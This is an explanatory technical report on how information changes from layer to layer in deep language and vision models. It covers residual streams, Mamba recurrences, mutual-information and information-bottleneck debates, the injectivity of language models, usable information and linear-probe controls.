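# How information changes from layer to layer in deep language and vision models

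## How a deep model passes information from layer to layer

A deep learning model for text or images cuts its input into pieces, assigns each piece a vector (a list of numbers), and then revises all the vectors once per layer before it produces an output. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 96 layers. The vector for one piece of the input after a given layer is called a hidden state. Anyone who has the model's weights can stop the computation at any layer and read the hidden states there.

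Some researchers do this to find out how the model works. Others use the hidden states as ready-made descriptions of a text or image for search, clustering or classification. Either way they have to pick a layer, and most pick the last one. Whether that is a good choice depends on what the layers keep, change and discard.

### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose it splits "The river bank flooded" into four tokens, one for each word. The model looks up a vector for each token in a learned table. In the original base model, these vectors had 512 numbers, and the model added a second vector to each to mark its position, because nothing else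 in that design represented word order. At this stage, the vector for "bank" depends only on the word and its position, so it would be the same if "bank" were the third word in a sentence about money.

Attention changes that. Each layer multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of each available token, divides by the square root of the key's length d, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The result is a weighted average of the values:

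Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose the scores for "bank" are 0 for "The", 2 for "river" and 1 for "bank" itself. The weights are then 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so about two thirds of the average comes from "river". The word "flooded" contributes nothing, because a model that predicts the next token uses a causal mask, which sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight of these operations in parallel in each layer. Each operation, called a "head", worked in 64 dimensions and had its own matrices, so different heads could draw on different tokens.

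The second half of the layer is a feedforward network, which works on each token separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the original transformer, the feed-forward network expanded each token's 512 numbers to 2,048, set the negative ones to zero and mapped the result back to 512. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so attention is the only part of a transformer layer that passes information from one token to another.

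The remaining ingredient is normalisation. LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale and shift: γ(v − μ)/σ + β. Doubling every entry of v leaves the result unchanged. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each addition, an arrangement now known as post-norm. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, proved that post-norm produces large gradients near the output at the start of training. In their German–English translation test, a post-norm model reached a score of only 8.45 on the BLEU scale unless they raised the learning rate gradually from near zero; with that warm-up it reached about 34. Pre-norm, which *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes as the current standard, normalises only the copy of the vector that enters each sub-layer:

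a = x(l) + Attention(LayerNorm(x(l)))

x(l+1) = a + FFN(LayerNorm(a))

Folding both steps into one function f, different for each layer, gives the update on which nearly everything else rests:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

### The residual stream

Because every layer applies this rule, the hidden state at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. A layer "reads" by projecting the stream into its own working space and "writes" by adding its output back. Whatever a layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer writes its negative.

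Space in the residual stream is limited because many neurons share its dimensions. Each feedforward network typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They also saw hints, based on the pattern of the weights, that some neurons and attention heads clear space by cancelling old content. However, their detailed analysis covered only toy models with one or two attention layers and no feedforward networks.

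A pre-norm model does not normalise the residual stream itself until a final LayerNorm just before the prediction. The stream vector can therefore grow longer with depth, and when it does, an update of a given size changes its direction less in a late layer than in an early one. BERT, a widely studied text model from 2018, uses post-norm, which rescales the vector inside every layer, so raw magnitudes from BERT and from a GPT-style model are not comparable.

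Some recent models no longer use the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report, describes two open-weight models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, whose stream holds several vectors for each token. The update is X(l+1) = B X(l) + C f(A X(l)), where A blends the parallel vectors into one input for the layer, C distributes the output among them, and B mixes them. The entries of B are non-negative and each of its rows and columns sums to 1, so the mixing cannot amplify the signal. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead make each layer's input a weighted average of the token vector and all earlier layers' outputs. The weights come from a softmax, as in attention, but over depth; *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the equations. As *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) notes, the model has to keep all those outputs in memory, and a version that needs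 less memory stores sums over blocks of layers. In either design, no single vector is obviously "the hidden state after layer 20". Pythia, Llama 3 and the other decoder models that researchers have measured most closely all use the plain sum.

### Mamba, and two directions of flow

To process a new token, a transformer needs the keys and values of every earlier token. State-space models instead carry a summary of fixed size along the text. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, proposed the best-known one. Inside a Mamba layer, each coordinate of the incoming vector has its own small recurrent state h, which changes at every token t:

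h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

y(t) = C(t) h(t)

A determines how much of the old state survives, B how much of the new input enters, and C what comes out. Earlier state-space models used the same values for every token. Mamba computes them from the current token, so it can add one token to the state and ignore the next. Gu and Dao tested this with a task in which the model must copy certain tokens scattered at random among filler. A network with a fixed recurrence reached 18.3% accuracy, while an otherwise identical network with a token-dependent recurrence reached 97.0%.

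In the simplest case, the state is one number and the rule becomes h(t) = (1 − g)h(t−1) + g·x(t), where the gate g lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token. Suppose the inputs for "The", "river" and "bank" are 1, 4 and 2, and the gates are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. Starting from zero, the state goes to 0.1, then 3.61, then 3.29. The state at "bank" again comes mostly from "river", which contributes 2.88 of the 3.29, but the mechanism is different. Attention reads a stored vector for "river" alone, while the recurrence has only the number 3.61, which already combines "The" and "river", and this limit matters for exact recall.

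All this happens within one layer, from left to right along the sentence. From layer to layer, a Mamba model works like a transformer. Each layer maps its result back to the width of the stream and adds it to the stream: x(l+1) = x(l) + Mamba(x(l)). Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, rely on this shared form to compare the two families, and stress that the recurrent state h evolves along the sequence, not across layers. Layer 11, for example, receives x from layer 10 but not h. The Mamba literature sometimes calls h a hidden state too, but this report calls h the recurrent state and x the hidden state.

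Layer numbers are not directly comparable between the families. Gu and Dao stack two Mamba blocks where a transformer has one attention–feedforward pair, so the midpoint is layer 24 in Mamba-1.4B but layer 12 in Pythia-1.4B, a transformer of similar size. Relative depth, from 0% at the input to 100% at the output, allows comparison. *Mamba-3* (2026), the latest revision, changes the recurrence and reports results for both the pure model and hybrids, which interleave attention layers with recurrent ones. In a hybrid, both kinds of layer write to the same stream.

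### Images, and what the models train on

Transformers need little change to process images. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image into square patches and gave the sequence of patches to a standard transformer. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches yields 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. This design, called the vision transformer, usually has no causal mask, so each patch can receive information from all the others.

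A model's pretraining objective, the task it first trains on, affects its hidden states at least as much as the type of input does. Most of the models that researchers have studied layer by layer use one of four kinds of objective.

Next-token prediction is the usual training objective for language models, including Mamba. The model multiplies the final hidden state of "bank" by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, then uses softmax to turn the resulting scores into probabilities. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the true next token, "flooded". In masked prediction, BERT's main objective, some tokens are hidden and the model predicts them from the context on both sides. In contrastive training, the model processes two altered versions of the same input, such as two crops of one photograph. The loss, whose standard form is InfoNCE, falls as their vectors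 move closer together and farther from the vectors of other inputs. Supervised training uses labels that people supplied, such as "lion".

These losses all apply at or near the top of the network. The lower layers change only through gradients passed back from the layers above, and no term in the loss measures how well the output of a lower layer, such as layer 12, would work as a summary.

### From many vectors to one

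A sentence of four tokens has four hidden states at each layer, but a search engine or classifier usually needs one vector. Pooling reduces the four to one. Suppose the hidden states have two numbers each, with (1, 1) for "The", (2, 5) for "river", (3, 4) for "bank" and (2, 6) for "flooded". Averaging them gives (2, 4). Taking the last token's state gives (2, 6). Using the last token makes sense in a causal model, where only that token has access to the whole sentence.

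Special tokens can distort the average. Many models put a start marker before the text, and its hidden state can be enormous. If that state is (100, 0), including it moves the example sentence's average from (2, 4) to (21.6, 3.2). Suppose a second four-word sentence has an average of (4, −2), at a right angle to the first. Including the marker in both averages raises their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) from 0 to 0.98, so two unrelated sentences look nearly identical. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, therefore leave out start, end, padding and similar tokens before they average. The pooling rule affects what a study measures, so two studies that use different rules can rank the same layers differently.

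### Three meanings of "information"

A claim that one layer "contains more information" than another can refer to any of three separate quantities: how much could be recovered from the layer in principle, how much is easy to read off, or how many directions its vectors vary in.

Mutual information measures what can be recovered from the hidden states in principle, however hard the decoding is. It is the number of bits by which knowing the hidden states reduces uncertainty about something else, such as a label. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so this number cannot rise with depth, a result known as the data processing inequality. It is hard to estimate in a real network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) illustrate how little mutual information has to do with usefulness by comparing a photograph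 of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout holds at least as much information, but a person could not decode it quickly enough to react to the lion.

Usable information is the information that a specified, limited type of decoder can extract. The decoder is usually a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on frozen hidden states. Usable information can increase with depth because a layer can do part of the decoding.

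Spread can be measured without labels. One measure is matrix-based entropy, which *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) applies at every depth of several models. Its simplest form is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the total variance along each principal direction. A low value means that a few directions account for most of the variance.

A toy network shows how the three differ. Its stream is three numbers wide. Each of its four equally likely inputs is a pair of signs, a and b, which can each be +1 or −1. The label is their product ab, which is +1 when the signs agree. The network has no normalisation.

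| Hidden state | Mutual information with ab | Best linear probe for ab | Mutual information with a | Matrix-based entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b, 0) | 1 bit | 75% | 1 bit | 0.69 |
| (a, b, ab) | 1 bit | 100% | 1 bit | 1.10 |
| (a, b, 10ab) | 1 bit | 100% | 1 bit | 0.11 |
| (0, 0, 10ab) | 1 bit | 100% | 0 bits | 0 |

At the input, the label is fully recoverable, but the best linear probe classifies only three of the four cases correctly. The first layer uses two feedforward neurons to write the label, ab, into the empty slot: ab = 1 − max(0, a − b) − max(0, b − a). Probe accuracy rises to 100%, although the layer has added no information. The second layer adds another 9ab to the same slot, which reduces entropy by nine tenths but loses no information. The third layer writes −a and −b, which cancel a and b. Entropy falls only from 0.11 to 0, but a can no longer be recovered. Treating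 the drop in entropy as a measure of lost information would therefore place most of the loss in the second layer, when all of it occurs in the third.

Trained models show a similar gap. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that hidden states vary mostly along one direction in transformers such as Pythia but spread far more evenly across directions in Mamba. Their linear probes, limited to the same number of dimensions, still recovered facts about equally well from both.

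### Why the last layer seemed the natural choice

Skean and colleagues call it a "common assumption" that the final layer gives the most useful representation for other tasks. On this view, early layers hold low-level cues such as edges or word identities, and each later layer refines them.

The early probing results fitted this picture well. Alain and Bengio studied ResNet-50, a convolutional image network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, whose 16 blocks also compute x + f(x). After each block, they trained a linear probe to predict the same classes. The probes' error was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first block, 0.76 after the seventh, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the last. It rose only once, by 0.01, at a point where the network shrinks the image.

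Part of that slope may come from the set-up. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the whole image, so the probe at the input received three numbers, one per colour, and the probe at the last block received 2,048. Improvement with depth also does not always reflect learning. In a small network for handwritten digits, they found that passing the images through untrained, random layers cut the probe error from 8% to 2%.

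The larger limitation is the choice of label. ResNet-50 ends in a linear classifier over the ImageNet classes, so training acts directly on the final hidden state to make those classes linearly separable. Alain and Bengio regard any separability in earlier layers as a by-product. Probing for the training labels therefore gives the last layer its greatest advantage. Odonnat and colleagues point out that the final layer may be the best one for a single-task network but not for a model meant to serve many tasks. A language model also ends in a linear classifier, but its classes are the possible next tokens, so a probe for a passage's topic or sentiment tests for something the training loss does not measure.

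## What mutual information can and cannot say about layers

Probe results depend on both the label and the probe chosen. Mutual information measures everything a layer holds about the input or the label, however the layer encodes it. It therefore seems to avoid dependence on a probe, but this generality is a weakness for comparing layers.

### Bits, and what processing cannot add

The entropy of a variable X measures the uncertainty about its value:

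H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 4,096 equally likely inputs has 12 bits. Shwartz-Ziv (2022), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, describes entropy as roughly the smallest number of yes-or-no questions that pin down the value. In this notation, mutual information is the entropy of X minus what remains of it once one knows a second variable, T:

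I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

If T only identifies which half of the 4,096 inputs X belongs to, 11 bits of uncertainty about X remain and the mutual information is 1 bit. Rotating T, rescaling it or recoding it in any other reversible way does not change the mutual information.

The data processing inequality, I(X;T₂) ≤ I(X;T₁), applies when a network computes T₂ from T₁ alone. For a transformer or Mamba, T₁ therefore has to be the full set of hidden states at a layer, one for every token. With Attention Residuals, a layer can also retrieve content from earlier layers' outputs that is missing from the previous layer's output, so T₁ has to include those stored outputs as well.

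The inequality applies to the layer as a whole, so a last-token embedding can gain information about the text with depth even though the layer gains none. Suppose a text has two tokens, each an independent coin flip. At the input, the second position's vector holds 1 bit about the text. If attention then copies in the first token, that vector holds 2 bits, but the two positions together already held 2 bits at the input.

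Averaging can produce the same effect. Suppose two states can each be 1 or −1. The average of 1 and −1 is 0, and so is the average of −1 and 1, so averaging loses their order. If a layer first doubles the second state, the four possible pairs all have different averages.

### The information bottleneck

In 1999, Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed a way to define a good summary T of an input X when the goal is to predict Y. The best summary minimises

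I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term penalises all the information T retains about the input, and the second rewards the information it retains about the target. When β is close to zero, the optimum collapses all inputs to one point. A large β favours keeping whatever helps predict the target. In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested judging the layers of a neural network by this standard, with I(X;T) and I(T;Y) as each layer's coordinates.

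Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, followed those coordinates through training. (Schwartz-Ziv is the paper's spelling of Shwartz-Ziv, who wrote the 2022 thesis.) Their network was tiny, with layers that narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. It sorted the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes. Each neuron applied the tanh function, which outputs values between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each neuron's output fell into for every input. They repeated this with 50 random initialisations.

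The curves showed that the layers first briefly gained information about the label, then slowly lost information about the input for most of the remaining training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each update from a small sample of the data. They also believed that this compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

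"Fit, then compress" describes how one layer changes during training. It is a separate claim from the data processing inequality, which compares different layers of the same network at a single point in training.

### How bins and noise shape the curves

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the tanh result, then replaced tanh with ReLU, the function max(0, x). With ReLU, the measured information about the input rose throughout training. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks that classified handwritten digits, using a different estimator.

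In their other tests, compression occurred without its supposed cause, randomness in the training updates, and without its supposed benefit, good generalisation. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every update used the full training set, which removes that randomness. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted, while a linear network generalised well without compressing.

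The underlying difficulty is that these networks contain no noise. If the input is continuous, its mutual information with a hidden state is generally infinite, because a real number can store unlimited detail in its digits. If the input is one of 4,096 patterns and each pattern produces a different hidden state, the mutual information is exactly 12 bits before, during and after training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the curves for the 2017 network flatten towards this constant as the bins shrink.

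A single neuron is enough to show how mutual information can rise and then fall. Saxe and colleagues analysed one that computes tanh(wx) for a normally distributed input. The version below has four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2, and uses the same 30 bins. Outputs for the negative inputs mirror those for the positive ones.

| Weight w | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = 2 | Binned estimate | True mutual information |
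|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.762 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 5 | 0.9999 | just under 1 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The outputs for 1 and 2 share a bin near zero when the weight is small and share the last bin when it is large. The estimate therefore goes up and down as the weight grows, even though the four outputs stay distinct and the network loses no information.

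Adding noise to measure mutual information has much the same effect, since it blurs outputs that lie close together. Either way, the measured value depends on a resolution that the researcher chose and the network never uses. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute the same function, and so generalise identically, but have different mutual information scores.

Goldfeld and colleagues instead made the noise part of the network by adding random Gaussian values to each neuron's output during both training and use. A later review, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), also distinguishes noise in the system from noise in the measurement. In a digit classifier, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 left validation errors at about 50, the same as without noise, while a standard deviation of 0.5 raised them to about 2,200.

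In a noisy network, the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is finite and can change during training. In a noisy version of the 2017 tanh network, it rose and then fell. The fall, called compression, happened when the hidden states of same-class inputs clustered so closely that the noise made them hard to distinguish. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier estimates, made by binning, had also been tracking this clustering. They found compression in a linear network and in a small network with a leaky version of ReLU too, so the saturation that Saxe and colleagues proposed as the explanation is only one way it can arise. Constraining the weights of the tanh network removed the compression, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint.

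The proponents had partly anticipated the problem. In a passage on "the crucial role of noise" in their 2017 paper, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby note that mutual information cannot distinguish simple deterministic functions from complex ones, and they recommend adding a small amount of noise to fix this. In his thesis, Shwartz-Ziv calls the later findings "conflicting". He points out that Goldfeld and colleagues did observe compression with a rigorous estimator, and that other researchers saw it early or late in training depending on the initial weights. He and Alemi also studied infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, for which many of the quantities have exact formulas.

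These replies support the view that compression, meaning clustering at a chosen resolution, occurs in some networks. They do not show that compression is a general law of training or the reason networks generalise.

Neither method extends easily to large layers. For one plot of the tiny network, Goldfeld and colleagues' error bound required 4 billion samples, but they used 4 million after checking that the estimate had stabilised. The number required grows exponentially with the width of the layer. Binning soon puts every input in its own cell. In the digit classifier, two bins per neuron were enough to separate nearly all of 10,000 images at every layer.

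### Distinct texts have distinct hidden states

Text is discrete, so for a language model the question is whether two different texts can ever produce the same hidden states. If they cannot, the hidden states T identify the text X, which means that H(X|T) = 0 and

I(X;T) = H(X)

at every layer. The same holds for any label Y that the text determines: I(Y;T) = H(Y), from the first layer to the last.

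Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that collisions almost never happen in decoder-only transformers, the causal type that most language models use. ("Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs.) The theorem has several conditions:

- The vocabulary and the context length are finite, and every layer has at least one attention head.
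- The components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. GELU, a common activation function, qualifies, but the ReLU of the original transformer does not.
- The initial weights are random draws from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, with probability 1, any two different prompts have different hidden states at their last token.

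The proof considers the squared distance between two prompts' last-token states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. If any choice of weights gives the prompts different states, the first case is ruled out, and random initial weights have probability zero of giving them the same state. When the prompts differ at an early token, Nikolaou and colleagues find such a choice by making one attention head attend to that token. The result still holds after training, because a gradient step can change the distribution of possible weights but cannot concentrate it on a set of volume zero.

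This construction needs only one attention head in one layer, so the argument also applies to a model cut off after its first layer. At the input, the last position's vector depends only on the last token and its position. After one layer, the vector in principle identifies the entire prompt. The data processing inequality permits this gain at a single position, but no further gain is possible, and the curve is flat in later layers.

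Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models by comparing the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. No pair was closer than their threshold of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway and 0.620 at the end. Hidden-state vectors can grow longer with depth, so the larger distances do not by themselves show that later layers separate texts better.

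They then recovered prompts from hidden states with an algorithm called SIPIT, which works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds, but it needs the states of all positions at the chosen layer. Recovering a prompt from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

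The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. A vector of 4,096 numbers stored in 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are more possible 4,000-token prompts than that, so some of them must share a last-token state. Most such prompts are gibberish, so this matters little for ordinary text. One can also create a collision deliberately, for example by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding. The theorem does not cover Mamba, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem.

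### What recent estimates measure

If the exact mutual information is constant, any change in an estimate of it across depth or training must come from the detail the estimate discards. Recent studies of language models discard quite different kinds of detail.

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) applied the bottleneck theory to language models with a softer kind of binning. They scale every hidden state to length 1, draw a set of random directions, and divide the state among them in proportions that depend on its cosine similarity to each. Averaging these proportions over many tokens gives one distribution per layer. The model's score is the entropy of that distribution, divided by its maximum and averaged over layers. The estimate of mutual information is this score minus the average score among tokens that share the same input. Conklin and colleagues define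 the input as the current token, or a sequence of two to four tokens, because most long texts occur only once.

OLMo2 7B, an open model with public training checkpoints, showed the two phases reported in 2017, with information about the input rising at first and then undergoing a long decline. The 32-billion-parameter version followed the same path, while the 1-billion version showed the initial rise but then failed to compress. Across 47 open models, the ratio of information about the next token to information about the current one correlated with average benchmark performance (r = 0.52).

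Conklin and colleagues estimate a value that is comparable across models on the same data, but they do not claim that it is the true entropy. The value reflects how tightly the directions of hidden states cluster when the recent tokens match. A model can lose information by this measure and still have a distinct hidden state for every text. Because the value is an average over layers, it cannot rank them.

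*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of hidden states at different layers of Llama 3.2-1B from 262,144 sentences, using an autoencoder that turns each state into a binary code. Once the autoencoder is fixed, the text determines the code, so the code's entropy equals its mutual information with the text. At a given layer, the estimate rises with the number of preceding tokens and then levels off. In deeper layers, it is higher at a given position and levels off after more tokens. This fits the picture of positions collecting context, but strictly speaking the first layer already brings in the whole context, so the rise in later layers shows context becoming prominent enough to register in a coarse code.

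*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) studies how far ahead a model plans. It learns discrete codes for blocks of hidden states and measures the mutual information between the codes of different blocks. The codes are designed to omit small variations that matter for the exact output but not for the question of planning.

*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) avoids binning by using expert selections, which are already discrete. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends a token to a few of many feedforward networks, called experts, so the mutual information between two layers' selections can be calculated from counts. In a 24-layer model, layers 1 to 7 shared a lot of information with one another, while the layers around the eleventh shared less with the layers at either end of the model. These results describe only the routing, and two layers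 could route tokens in unrelated ways and still have hidden states that determine the same text.

*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) still uses hard bins. It compares the hidden states of different agents by sorting the values of sampled neurons into 8 bins and averaging the mutual information over pairs of neurons. This average can miss a dependence that involves more than two neurons. If two neurons in one agent hold independent random signs, a and b, and a neuron in the other agent holds their product, each pair of neurons across the agents has 0 bits of mutual information, although a and b together determine the product.

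Contrastive losses provide another estimate of mutual information. Skean and colleagues use log N minus the InfoNCE loss, which is a lower bound on mutual information for a batch of N samples. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that such an estimate cannot exceed log N, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 samples, however much information the hidden states hold. Skean and colleagues pair this lower bound with an upper bound, the entropy of the hidden states, which they interpret as matrix-based entropy. The toy state (a, b, 10ab) from the previous section does not fit that interpretation, because it holds 2 bits about its input but its matrix-based entropy is only about 0.16 bits.

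### Usable information

Xu and colleagues proposed to make the limits of the decoder part of the definition. One first chooses a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers that output probabilities. H_V(Y|T) is the lowest average loss, −log p(correct answer), that any member of V can achieve when it sees the hidden state T. H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest loss without seeing T. The usable information is the improvement:

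I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|T)

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. V must always allow a predictor to ignore T, which ensures that the result is never negative.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with encryption. An encrypted message and its decrypted version contain the same information about the sender's plans, since unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But the encrypted version has almost no usable information for a reader who cannot break the code, so decrypting it creates usable information.

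In the toy network from the previous section, the first layer does the same for a linear probe. At the input, the best linear classifier gets three of the four cases right, but the usable information about the label ab is 0 bits. Shifting probability towards the correct answers in those three cases adds at least as much loss on the fourth as it removes from the three, so the classifier does best on this measure by answering "50%" every time. Once the first layer has written out ab, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, so usable information rises to 1 bit while mutual information stays the same.

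Processing can increase usable information, which Xu and colleagues describe as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use. The two statements are compatible because the inequality holds for mutual information but does not apply to usable information.

Usable information is also easier to estimate. If the family of predictors is simple enough, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. Xu and colleagues prove explicit bounds on this error, including one for linear predictors. Predictors can still overfit the sample if the family is too rich, or miss the relationship entirely if it is too simple.

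Unlike mutual information, usable information can fall with depth and then recover. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify each input token from its hidden state in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models. The probes did well in the earliest layers, worst around the middle, and somewhat better later, before declining again near the output. For the causal models in this group, the injectivity result implies that the token remains recoverable at every layer, so the dip reflects how easily a linear probe can read the token.

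The result of comparing two layers also depends on the direction of the comparison. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, note that a layer's input can always be mapped to its output, because the layer itself does so, but that mapping the output back to the input is likely to fail. They attribute the failure to lost information. In a causal language model, where distinct texts keep distinct states, the failure may instead mean that the reverse map is too complex for the chosen family of maps.

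A stronger decoder can extract the same amount of information from two layers even when a weaker one extracts different amounts. In the toy network, a probe with two ReLU neurons can compute ab, so it extracts 1 bit both from the input and from the first layer's output.

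## What linear probes recover at each depth

Researchers often use linear probes to estimate the usable information in each layer. Because a probe is a trained model, its score reflects both the hidden states and what the probe learned from its training labels. Several controls help separate the two.

### Training a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, looked for the depth at which the truth of a statement becomes readable. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The simplest of their datasets contains 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false. For each layer, they did the following:

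1. Run every sentence through the frozen model and save the final token's hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers.
2. Set aside 30% of the sentences for testing.
3. Subtract the average training state μ from every state.
4. Compute p = σ(w·(h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Adjust the vector w over 1,000 steps so that p moves towards 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones.
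5. Score the finished probe on the test sentences.

Training a linear probe changes only its weights, w. Training a probe at every layer gives a curve of probe performance over depth. The layer with the best performance is an oracle layer. Odonnat and colleagues found that the result also depends on which vector within a layer the probe takes as input.

Poulis and colleagues score their probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, perfect separation is 1, and 0 means that the probe scores every false statement above every true one. Other studies report accuracy, which has to be compared with a baseline. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), probes on the best layers of BERT tagged words by part of speech with about 97% accuracy,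 compared with 90.5% for a probe on GloVe vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence.

A linear probe can score low even when the information is present. When Liu and colleagues probed ELMo, a 2018 recurrent language model, for grammatical errors, a linear probe scored 29 and a probe with one hidden layer scored 47.

### Random labels, untrained networks and description length

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so "bank" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it occurs. They then trained a second probe to predict the random tags, which it can do only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the gap between accuracy on the real tags and accuracy on the random ones "selectivity".

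A linear probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points of accuracy on real tags, but it let the probe do nearly as well on random ones.

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe's accuracy was 0.6 points lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to read there.

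*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random-label control rewards pure memorising, because a word such as "love" always gets the same random tag but is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that random-label accuracy dropped substantially on a randomly initialised model, so it depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. Researchers also adapt the random labels to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a state's position alone could predict the label, so the control shuffled labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

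An untrained network provides another baseline. Hewitt and Liang put a random recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, and a linear probe still tagged 96.3% of words correctly, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. The difference in selectivity was larger, at 20.6 against 31.4. When Liu and colleagues randomised all of ELMo, its first layer averaged 39 across many tasks, compared with 79 in the trained model.

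Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Suppose a sender must transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any prediction, and both sides train the same probe on them. They use that probe to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total cost in bits is

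L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁) is the probability that the current probe assigns to the labels in the next block. The code length is short when the probe can learn the rule from a few examples.

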